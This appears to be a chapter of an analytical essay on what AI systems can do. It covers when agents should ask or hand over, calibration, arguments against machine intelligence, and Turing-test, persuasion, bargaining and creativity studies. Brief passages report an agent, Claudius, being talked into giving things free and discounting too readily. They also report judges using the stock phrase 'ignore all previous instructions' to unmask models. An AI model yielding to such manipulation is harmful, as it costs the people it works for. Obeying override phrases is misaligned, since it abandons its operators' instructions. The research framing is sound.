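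Asking the customer to clarify is often cheaper than continuing or handing over to a person. Suppose there is an 8% chance that an agent has misunderstood an order, and acting on a misunderstanding would cost $40. Continuing would cost $3.20 on average, and handing over would cost $4. If asking reduced the chance of a misunderstanding to 2%, and the customer's annoyance at being asked were valued at 40 cents, asking would cost $0.40 + 0.02 × $40 = $1.20 on average.

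### Confidence in unfamiliar cases

To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate its own probability of error. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. An overconfident agent keeps cases it should hand over to an employee. If it reports a 5% risk where the true risk is 20%, each of those cases costs $8 on average, twice what it would cost to have an employee handle it.

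Even a calibrated agent may hand over the wrong cases. In the earlier example, a system errs on 1% of usual inputs and 30% of unusual ones, and 2% of inputs are unusual. If it can't tell the two kinds apart and always reports its average error rate of 1.58% as the risk, it is calibrated but never hands anything over, even though each unusual case costs an average of 0.30 × $40 = $12. The table gives the cost of 1,000 cases, assuming that employees make no mistakes.

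| | 2% unusual | 20% unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps every case | $632 | $2,720 |
| Agent hands over the unusual cases | $472 | $1,120 |
| Employees take every case | $4,000 | $4,000 |

When the share of unusual cases rises to 20%, the agent still reports a 1.58% risk of error, but its true error rate is 6.8%, so it is no longer calibrated. The cost of failing to recognise unusual cases rises from $160 to $1,600 per 1,000 cases.

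Developers check and adjust a system's confidence using past cases, so its calibration tends to fail when new cases differ from them (distribution shift). The failure is particularly hard to detect when the right responses change but the messages look the same (concept shift), because the system stays just as confident while its accuracy falls. A sudden change can also leave too few employees to take over, as can happen to remote staff when many robotaxis need help at once.

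A company can check whether its agent is overconfident by having employees review a random sample of the cases it handled without calling in a person. If the agent's average estimated risk of error was 2% and the reviewers find 14 errors in 200 cases, the real error rate is probably several times higher than the estimate. Complaints alone are less reliable, because some customers accept the wrong order or never come back.

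### Do LLMs ask questions or admit doubt?

Recent research suggests that LLMs often answer when they should ask a question or decline to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training LLMs to reason made them worse at declining. Using a larger model helped little, but carefully written instructions did help. LLMs also answered too early in the experiments with split requests and in some conversations in the Oxford medical trial. These results come mostly from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may ask more often.

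The way developers test LLMs may encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore only help the score. They propose telling the model in advance how many points a wrong answer will cost. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, the expected score for answering is

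(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p

This is above zero only if p is less than 10%, the same threshold as when a mistake costs $40 and an employee costs $4. A developer could therefore choose a penalty that matches a particular business's costs.

Agents have less reason to ask questions in tests with simulated customers, such as tau-bench, because the simulators tend to be more forthcoming than real people. Companies publish little about whether their agents call for help at the right time. Perplexity, an AI search company, told the news site TechCrunch that people occasionally supported its shopping agent, but Shivam notes that the company did not say how often. OpenAI designed Operator to return control to the user when it got stuck. This avoids showing private details to a contractor, but it depends on the agent recognising that it is stuck.

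An agent that expresses doubt also has to take it to someone who can settle the question. In the newsroom trial, Claudius reported the suspicious board documents to Cash, another agent built on the same model. If the payment software had required a designated person to approve making everything free, the journalists would have had to persuade that person too.

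## Do any arguments show that some tasks must stay beyond machines?

Most of the failures so far have practical remedies, such as a spending limit, a clarifying question or fresher training data. But some philosophers and scientists argue that certain human abilities will stay beyond machines whatever engineers do. If such an argument has a false premise, or its conclusion doesn't follow, it hasn't ruled the ability out, though that doesn't prove machines will acquire it.

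### Turing and the missing rules

Turing (1950) answered nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One of them, the argument from informality of behaviour, starts from the fact that people cope with situations no rule foresaw. A driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but a fault might turn both on together. Stopping seems safest, yet it could cause some further difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality. The argument continues:

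1. If people lived by a complete set of rules of conduct, they would be machines.
2. No such set of rules exists.
3. So people are not machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow. If Rex is a poodle, he is a dog, but if he isn't a poodle, he may still be a dog, such as a spaniel. Turing therefore tried to improve the argument by replacing rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Every machine obeys laws of behaviour, so if people obeyed none, they would not be machines. But the argument now needs the premise that no complete laws of human behaviour exist, and scientists can only report that they haven't found any.

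Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would respond to a number they hadn't tried. The program followed exact laws, but observers had little hope of discovering them. Being unpredictable therefore doesn't set people apart from machines. The example also suggests that some lawful behaviour can't be learned from records of behaviour alone, which are often all that developers of learned systems have.

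### Lovelace and originality

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She said that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. As a general argument against creative machines, this becomes:

1. A machine does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Originating something means going beyond such orders.
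3. So a machine can't originate anything.

Turing pointed out that Lovelace was describing the machines she had evidence about, which doesn't settle what other machines could do. He also questioned whether human originality is so different, since a person's new idea may grow out of something they were taught. He answered the related claim that machines never surprise anyone by saying that they often surprised him, because people don't foresee everything that follows from what they know. Surprise is a weak test of originality, though, because a pair of dice can also surprise people.

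Turing's most effective reply was to propose building a program like a child's mind and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it, so it would no longer make sense to say that the machine did only what someone knew how to order. Present systems fit this description well. Nobody ordered Claudius to promise deliveries in a blue blazer, and Anthropic doesn't know why it did. The first premise is therefore false of learned systems, at least in its ordinary sense. But that promise was useless, and showing that a machine can produce something both new and good requires evidence from its work.

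### Dreyfus and the background

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his day in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, sums up his view as the claim that computers lack a body, a childhood and a cultural practice, and so can't acquire humanlike intelligence. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People cope with everyday situations by drawing on a background of skills and habits, which they get from having a body and growing up among other people.
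2. Nobody can write this background out in full as facts and rules.
3. A computer has only the facts and rules that programmers write for it.
4. So a computer can't cope as people do.

A waiter, for example, might learn not to interrupt diners who are deep in conversation. But he should interrupt if the kitchen is about to close, if one of them is choking, or if they have been trying to catch his eye. Each exception has its own exceptions, and an experienced waiter doesn't consult a list of them.

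Fjelland reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, replied that Dreyfus had shown only what rule-based systems that don't learn can't do. This is a good argument against the third premise, because the programmers of a learned system write instructions for adjusting numbers, not for waiting at table, and the system can pick up regularities that nobody has put into words. In Turing's terms, it obeys laws of behaviour without having a list of rules of conduct.

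However, learning doesn't remove the first premise. A system still needs some source for the background, and people rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. Few novelists mention that their characters' feet are touching the floor. A language model can infer some of this from what writers do mention, but it isn't obvious how much. Fjelland thinks the remaining gap is permanent. He argues that chatbots will always be unreliable because a computer isn't in the world and so can't, in principle, tell an object from a representation of it.

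Driverless cars are a useful test of Dreyfus's argument, because they have sensors but no human upbringing. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. Either dealing safely with pedestrians needs less of the human background than Dreyfus's argument suggests, or driving data and sensors can supply enough of it. But driverless cars have also driven into emergency scenes that most adults would recognise at once, which is the kind of mistake we would expect if Dreyfus were right.

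### The claim that dialogue has no model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith have tried to give a mathematical argument that covers learned systems too. They argue against artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they understand as a machine with intelligence at least equal to a human being's. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, start from conversation:

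1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. A computer program can only carry out a mathematical model.
3. So no program can reproduce human dialogue in general.
4. A machine without that ability would not have AGI.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith support the first premise by arguing that dialogue breaks the assumptions of every known type of model. They also argue that it varies as much as human culture does, so no collection of examples could be large enough, and that its meaning depends on things people leave unsaid. In their example, how long a pause should last depends on whether the speakers are at a cocktail party or a remembrance dinner, what they know about each other and whether one of them is looking at his phone. The pause may mean that the conversation is over or that the two are in a battle of wills.

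Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Many traditional models assume the Markov property, meaning that the next step in a process depends only on the present one. Landgrebe and Smith are right that dialogue lacks this property, since a remark can refer to something said an hour ago. But an LLM doesn't need that assumption, because it predicts its next words from the whole conversation, as far as its context window allows. Landgrebe and Smith also compare an utterance to radioactive decay, as something purely random and unrelated to what came before. This can't be true of most conversation. Someone who asks the time usually gets an answer about the time, and LLMs could not learn to continue text if it had no such regularities.

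Landgrebe and Smith also argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, couldn't produce a convincing conversationalist, because dialogue has no winner and no automatic score. Developers have since worked around this by asking people to compare replies, training a second model to predict their preferences and using its predictions as scores. This method can make an LLM too eager to please, as the shop's customers found, but it removes the obstacle as Landgrebe and Smith described it.

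The argument about unsaid meaning is stronger. In the Oxford medical trial, participants often left out information the LLM needed. A text record shows what someone said next, but only sometimes what they had understood.

### What "non-ergodic" means

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2nd ed., 2025; first published 2022), Landgrebe and Smith apply the argument to human intelligence as a whole, with separate chapters on language and social interaction. They say that intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one whose parts keep affecting each other and whose behaviour changes with its history and surroundings. The weather and the economy are other examples. They argue that mathematics can only partly model such systems, so no computer can reproduce their behaviour.

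Whether these systems are ergodic is central to the argument. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across many cases at once. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one person rolling it 10,000 times gets about the same average as 10,000 people each rolling it once. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the mean across all players grows by 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the mean reaches £265 after 20 rounds (100 × 1.05<sup>20</sup>). But one win and one loss turn £100 into £90, so a player with ten of each has only £35. About three in four players end up with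 less than they started with, while a few lucky ones pull up the mean.

Non-ergodic behaviour isn't necessarily hard to model, although it is a mistake to use one average for every person. Suppose that in the game with two doors, half of all people always go left and the other half always go right. The average across people is 50% left, while any one person's average over time is 0% or 100%, so the process is non-ergodic. An agent could still predict each partner perfectly after watching a single round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble has tidy mathematics and say that real complex systems don't. In that case, the argument has to depend on the other properties of complex systems.

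Another argument is that a system in use will always meet some people and situations from outside its training distribution, so low error in training and testing doesn't guarantee that it will perform well later. This is correct, and Instacart's model did lose accuracy in March 2020. But a system without a guarantee of success isn't certain to fail, and people have no such guarantee in new situations either. Instacart's model kept much of its accuracy and soon regained most of what it had lost.

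### Would an approximation be enough?

The computer scientist William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, thinks the argument sets the wrong standard. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the book's demand that self-driving cars have "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which human drivers don't have. He suggests asking instead whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if they have some new kinds that people would avoid. In general, a machine would only need to fall within the range of human ability, and wouldn't have to copy anyone's brain.

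Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection. They say that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that solves an unfamiliar problem on its first attempt. They accept that partial models exist, and count LLMs among them because they get syntax mostly right. But they argue that a model captures regularities, whereas intelligence is the ability to respond well, without preparation, when those regularities no longer hold. In such situations, an approximation of past behaviour might not help at all.

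Most new situations are new combinations of familiar parts, like a refund request for a wedding cake that arrived in the wrong city. The general argument would be strong if new situations had nothing in common with old ones. It doesn't show how quickly a system's performance falls as situations become less familiar, but researchers can measure this.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict, more specifically, that tests with constantly renewed material will expose machines, because machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long message is a new sequence and machines handle many of them. The cipher experiment with GPT-4 is a fairer test, and in it the model lost most of its accuracy on improbable messages, but not all of it.

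People's own abilities pose a problem for the argument. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) calls a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough to rely on for the purpose at hand. Nobody has an adequate model of a heckler, yet a good comedian can deal with hecklers. If people can cope without such a model, a machine's lack of one doesn't show that the machine can't cope. Landgrebe and Smith would say that people cope by means that no computer has, but this assumes what their argument was supposed to prove.

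### No known model or no possible model?

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith move from "no known mathematics can do this" to "no mathematics can". Smith seems to leave room for new mathematics in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), where he says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Such a revolution is very unlikely, but a proof of impossibility would have to rule it out. Landgrebe and Smith now add that they don't think the human mind could create such mathematics, even with the help of computers. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what future mathematicians can do, not a proof.

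Engineers also don't always need a model of what they build. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay by a reader of that blog, notes that people often build things they don't understand. It suggests that the argument from complexity may instead show that nobody can give formal guarantees about how an intelligent system will behave. This conclusion fits the evidence on learned systems better, since developers were able to make LLMs without being able to predict everything they will do.

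Attempts to prove the opposite are no more successful. One uses a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that network, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas people keep changing. Another uses the principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that such a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles. Both replies are sound, but they leave open whether training can produce a system good enough for a given task.

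### Forecasts with a condition attached

In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning professor Michael Osborne, both of Oxford, estimated that 47% of American jobs were exposed to automation. They expected three bottlenecks to protect much of the rest: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and the ability to perceive and handle objects in unstructured settings such as a home. They rated the risk as low for journalists, scientists and software engineers, and high for telemarketers and fashion models. This was a judgement about foreseeable technology, not about what machines can ever do, so a machine that wrote good articles would only make it outdated.

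Ten years later, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne revised each part. On social tasks, they now thought AI could automate most things people do remotely. Call-centre work might disappear, but people would still handle long-standing relationships that depend on trust and meeting in person. On creative tasks, they expected AI to be good at recombining existing ideas, so it could write another Batman plot but not *The Seventh Seal*.

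Frey and Osborne argue that training needs a goal to optimise, and that nobody can specify in advance what would make something radically new count as good. Marcel Duchamp exhibited a urinal as art in *Fountain*, and they ask what prompt could have led an AI to that idea. A developer might reply that a system could produce thousands of odd suggestions and let people choose. Frey and Osborne would say that much of the creativity lies in the choosing, so a fair test has to record who chose.

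They also expected AI to stay mainly in structured, low-stakes settings, because driving involves too many rare events and people won't accept fatal mistakes. This prediction has held up poorly, since Waymo now runs robotaxis in many American cities, although the cars still have trouble with rare events.

In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (October 2023), Frey and Osborne repeated that the bottlenecks of 2013 would hold "in the absence of major breakthroughs". They thought that developers were running out of training text and that models trained on average writing would produce average writing. Their forecast is hard to test because they didn't define a major breakthrough. Whenever a machine gets past a bottleneck, someone could say that a breakthrough must have happened.

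### What each position predicts

Failures by today's systems can't prove that a task is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith accept this and say that flaws in AI benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without proving their own case against it. A success can refute a claim that a task is impossible, but only if the claim was specific enough beforehand.

| Position | Social tasks | Creative tasks | Evidence against it |
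|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | By about 2000, an average questioner has no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes | Machines eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields | Machines still fail after long and varied training |
| Lovelace's objection | No clear prediction | Machines add nothing to what people give them | Valuable new work whose central idea no person supplied |
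| Dreyfus | Machines fail where people rely on an unspoken background | Machines fail where the work draws on bodily or cultural experience | A system with no body or upbringing judges such cases as well as people do |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Machines manage routine exchanges but not open-ended conversation | Machines fail when a task is unlike their training material | People can talk to a machine about anything without making allowances for it |
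| Frey and Osborne | Machines take over remote, routine dealings but not relationships built on trust | Machines recombine existing ideas but make no conceptual leaps | Machines do either of the protected tasks without a major breakthrough |

Landgrebe and Smith's position can be tested most clearly in social conversation. In 2019, they thought that systems might learn to book a haircut by phone, but that only a machine with AGI could manage social chat. They said such a machine would have to discuss an open-ended range of topics without requiring extra effort from the other person. If a system meets that standard, they will have to give up either the claim that social chat needs AGI or the claim that AGI is impossible.

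## Which social tasks can systems now do with unpredictable people?

Researchers can test claims like Landgrebe and Smith's about social chat with Turing's imitation game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. The judge can ask anything and has a reason to be difficult, so the test is harder for a machine than a chat with a polite simulated customer. Passing it still doesn't meet Landgrebe and Smith's standard, because a machine can get through a few minutes of questions without being good company for an evening.

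### Five minutes with a suspicious stranger

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The judge wrote to both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, and a typical game had about eight messages. Each participant judged four games and played the human witness in four others.

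The researchers told every LLM that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak machine. A third experiment used 15-minute games and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine about 50% of the time.

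| | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
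| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Judges correctly identified GPT-4.5 with its persona 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that judges would be right at most 70% of the time by about 2000, so his prediction came true about 25 years late.

GPT-4.5 could score above 50% because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and it fitted their idea of a person better than many real people did. The human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have matched the model if told to act like a shy 19-year-old. Some judges similarly picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

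Earlier programs usually did worse. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal for fooling half the judges (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025, *A Rigorous Turing Test*). In 2014, the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led the judges to forgive its mistakes. More than 1.5 million people played the online game "Human or Not?", in which they chatted to one partner for two minutes. When that partner was a bot, players identified it correctly 60% of the time, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

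### What the judges tried

Most of Jones and Bergen's judges asked ordinary questions. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective for telling the LLM from the human. Training text contains many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, which an LLM can use in its answers.

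Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keys, or tried a standard trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either. Jones and Bergen don't know whether strange messages worked because they took the models outside the usual range of conversation or because skilful judges happened to send them. The first explanation would fit the cipher experiment, in which GPT-4 lost most of its accuracy on improbable messages. Assigning strategies to judges at random would show which explanation is right.

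An LLM can pass as human with ordinary judges and still differ from people in ways that another program can detect. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave LLMs pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 78% of the time. The human judges had been right in 53% of all the five-minute games, though the benchmark may use a different mix of games.

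People who used chatbots often or knew more about LLMs were no better judges. Jones and Bergen suggest testing experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, and letting them practise with feedback.

### Longer conversations

Temtsin and colleagues ran Turing tests with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges spoke to GPT-4-Turbo and a person for an average of 14 minutes and identified the LLM in 36 of 37 tests. The researchers suggest that LLMs may have passed in other studies because the time limits were short.

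The evidence for that explanation is weak. In Temtsin and colleagues' data, longer games did not make judges significantly more accurate, and GPT-5 did well in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games. The model and its instructions are a more likely cause. GPT-4-Turbo is older than most of the models Jones and Bergen tested, and Temtsin and colleagues had told it to answer in formal language, which few students use in a chat. GPT-4o also did badly in San Diego when it had no persona.

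A test in Finland gave judges even longer, with games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected GPT-5.2 to fail because LLMs are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Of the 36 participants, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the LLM and 3 were undecided.

GPT-5.2 also wrote its own persona. The researchers gave it the experiment description that the human participants had received and asked it to write instructions for a convincing imitator. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had suggested that LLMs could appear human but perhaps couldn't work out what that would take. GPT-5.2 seems to have done both, though the researchers helped by having it match the length of the human's answers.

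Judges gave a verdict after every question as well as at the end. Segersven and Henttonen scored these verdicts with the formula

score = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

Scores range from −1, if every verdict was wrong, to 1, if every verdict was right. Judges scored −0.35 when they relied on language, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and GPT-5.2 could easily produce it. They scored 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 when they looked for known weaknesses of LLMs. The last figure comes from only 24 verdicts and could be due to chance.

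The Finnish test is less demanding than its length suggests. Each judge asked about five questions, so they saw fewer messages than the judges in the 15-minute games in the United States. With 36 games, the true share of correct final verdicts could plausibly be from 32% to 63%. That range rules out the near-perfect detection that Temtsin and colleagues found, but judges may still have a modest ability to spot the LLM.

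Specialised groups may be harder to fool. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. The students in San Diego were also better judges than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life, but most of the time they still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student.

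### Changing people's minds

A machine that can pass for human may not be able to influence people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested influence directly in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side.

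The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's ratings, compared with a neutral chat about another topic, and how much more the AI systems changed them.

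| Human persuaders | Change in rating (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

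The AI systems were more persuasive largely because they said more. They wrote an average of 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to messages of human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

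Persuading someone with many claims is a different skill from understanding an unusual person. A persuader who offers 37 claims is more likely to hit on one that matters to a particular listener, even without knowing which. Nobody could say so much so quickly in a face-to-face conversation. But AI systems limited in how much they could say still matched the coached debaters, so volume doesn't account for all of their ability to persuade.

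In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type their appeals, which may have made them less persuasive than usual.

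Participants could argue, change the subject or leave after the second exchange, but they had no particular reason to be difficult. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who disagreed most at the start. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

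The study is less informative about people who don't take the conversation seriously. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether participants were engaged, and excluded those who failed. This is sensible in a study of persuasion, but it probably removed some of the people who typed nonsense or played along as a joke, so we can't tell from the averages how the AI systems would have handled them.

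Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Bargaining

A refusal usually matters more in negotiation than in persuasion, because a negotiator can lose the whole deal. The best-known early success in negotiation was Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before moving at the same time. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. One part of the program wrote messages, and another planned moves by predicting what the other players would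 do. Its developers kept these predictions close to how people had played in recorded games, because an agent trained only by playing against itself can learn conventions that people don't follow.

Cicero's opponents could lie and break promises, but Diplomacy still gave them all the same aim and a short list of legal moves. Someone selling a used bicycle may meet a buyer who would rather go without the bicycle than feel cheated. Suppose the bicycle is worth £20 to the seller and £80 to the buyer. A buyer who cared only about money would accept any price below £80, so a program that assumes all buyers are like this might ask for £79. If only 30% of real buyers accept £79, the seller gains an average of 0.3 × £59 = £17.70. If 80% would accept £60, asking for £60 would gain the seller an average of 0.8 × £40 = £32. In this invented example, the program's wrong assumption about buyers cuts the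 seller's average gain by nearly half.

Experiments in which LLMs bargain with each other can't measure that cost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations about supplies, all between LLMs. Researchers can easily vary who makes the first offer or how patient each side is in such experiments. But two LLMs may agree quickly because they share a habit, as two Overcooked agents can when they have trained together. An LLM playing a customer may also be more reasonable than real customers are, as in tau-bench.

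Anthropic's shop provides some evidence from real customers, over weeks rather than minutes. Claudius, which ran the shop, gave discounts too readily, the opposite problem to the seller who asks for £79. An agent that argues well for a policy may therefore still negotiate poorly if it won't hold out for a good price. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that experienced negotiators or salespeople might do better against AI than the people they tested.

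### Groups, long relationships and meeting in person

In a group, a system has to keep track of who knows what, who is addressing whom and who is on whose side. Cicero dealt with six other players, but messaged them privately, one at a time. Claudius faced a group in the newsroom's shared chat, but the group's size may not be why it gave in.

Researchers have also designed Turing tests for groups. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the Turing Game, in which two people and a machine talk together. The people win only if both correctly identify the machine, so the machine can succeed by taking sides or turning them against each other, which it can't do when each conversation is private. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) extends the idea to several people and several AI systems.

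The judges in Finland had up to 100 minutes, and the people in the persuasion experiments talked to strangers, so these studies don't show how systems handle long relationships. Someone who has talked to the same system for six months may refer to an old argument, notice that it always gives the same kind of advice, or behave differently after a bereavement. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends, or doctors and their patients, already trust each other to some extent, so an AI that persuades better than a stranger may not persuade better than a friend. They also don't know whether repeated conversations would stop the persuasive effect from fading.

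These results fit Frey and Osborne's forecast that AI would take over remote dealings but not relationships built on trust. The successes in conversation and persuasion were all remote, and none depended on an existing relationship.

AI systems seem easier to detect in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges who listened to spoken dialogues correctly distinguished humans from machines about 73% of the time. In text, judges' accuracy was at or below chance against the best models with personas. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges in the speech test listened to dialogues instead of asking their own questions. A voice assistant could also sound artificial and still understand its user well.

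A robot that meets people in person also has to stand at a comfortable distance, look at the right person and notice when someone wants to leave. The Loebner Prize reserved its gold medal for a machine that could pass a version of the Turing test with a robotic body, and never awarded it. Temtsin and colleagues know of no current technology that could pass. A robot in a hospital waiting room has to notice when someone is too embarrassed to say why they came, but it doesn't have to pass for a nurse. A test of whether it can notice this would have to include people who are that embarrassed.

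## Which creative tasks can systems now do?

Persuasion has clear measures of success, such as the size of a donation. Creative work is harder to score, because people disagree about what is good. Psychologists usually define creative work as both novel and valuable, meaning suited to its purpose. This definition excludes a page of random words, which has no value, and a standard letter of condolence, which is valuable but not novel.

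A system can write a good story and still give nearly the same story to everyone who asks. It can also write well alone but be a poor partner on stage, where someone else may change the plot at any moment. Tests of single works, variety and live performance can therefore produce different results.

### Naming ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. To score them, a program represents each word as a long list of numbers, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it in text. If we treat two lists as arrows, the similarity of the words is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The score is

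100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

Ten words make 45 pairs, and an average similarity of 0.2 across those pairs gives a score of 80. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that "rosemary" and "prickle" are further apart than "shoes" and "soccer". People who score well also tend to do well on older creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a brick.

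Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared LLMs with 100,000 people. Several LLMs released by June 2025 beat the average person, but none matched the average of the top half. If scores follow a bell curve, that average lies at about the 79th percentile, so at least about a fifth of people scored higher than every model. GPT-4 at its most random setting scored 85.6, higher than 72% of people. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, had found that GPT-4 with its randomness switched off scored higher than 96% of a different sample, so its exact rank isn't very meaningful.

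Newer models have not steadily improved. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, did clearly worse than GPT-4. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that scores rose with size but the gains shrank. Their fitted curves peak at about 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for the word task and about 500 billion for writing film synopses, assuming they measured size in billions. A curve of this type has to turn down somewhere, so the peaks aren't good evidence that the largest models are worse. The researchers also had to estimate the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

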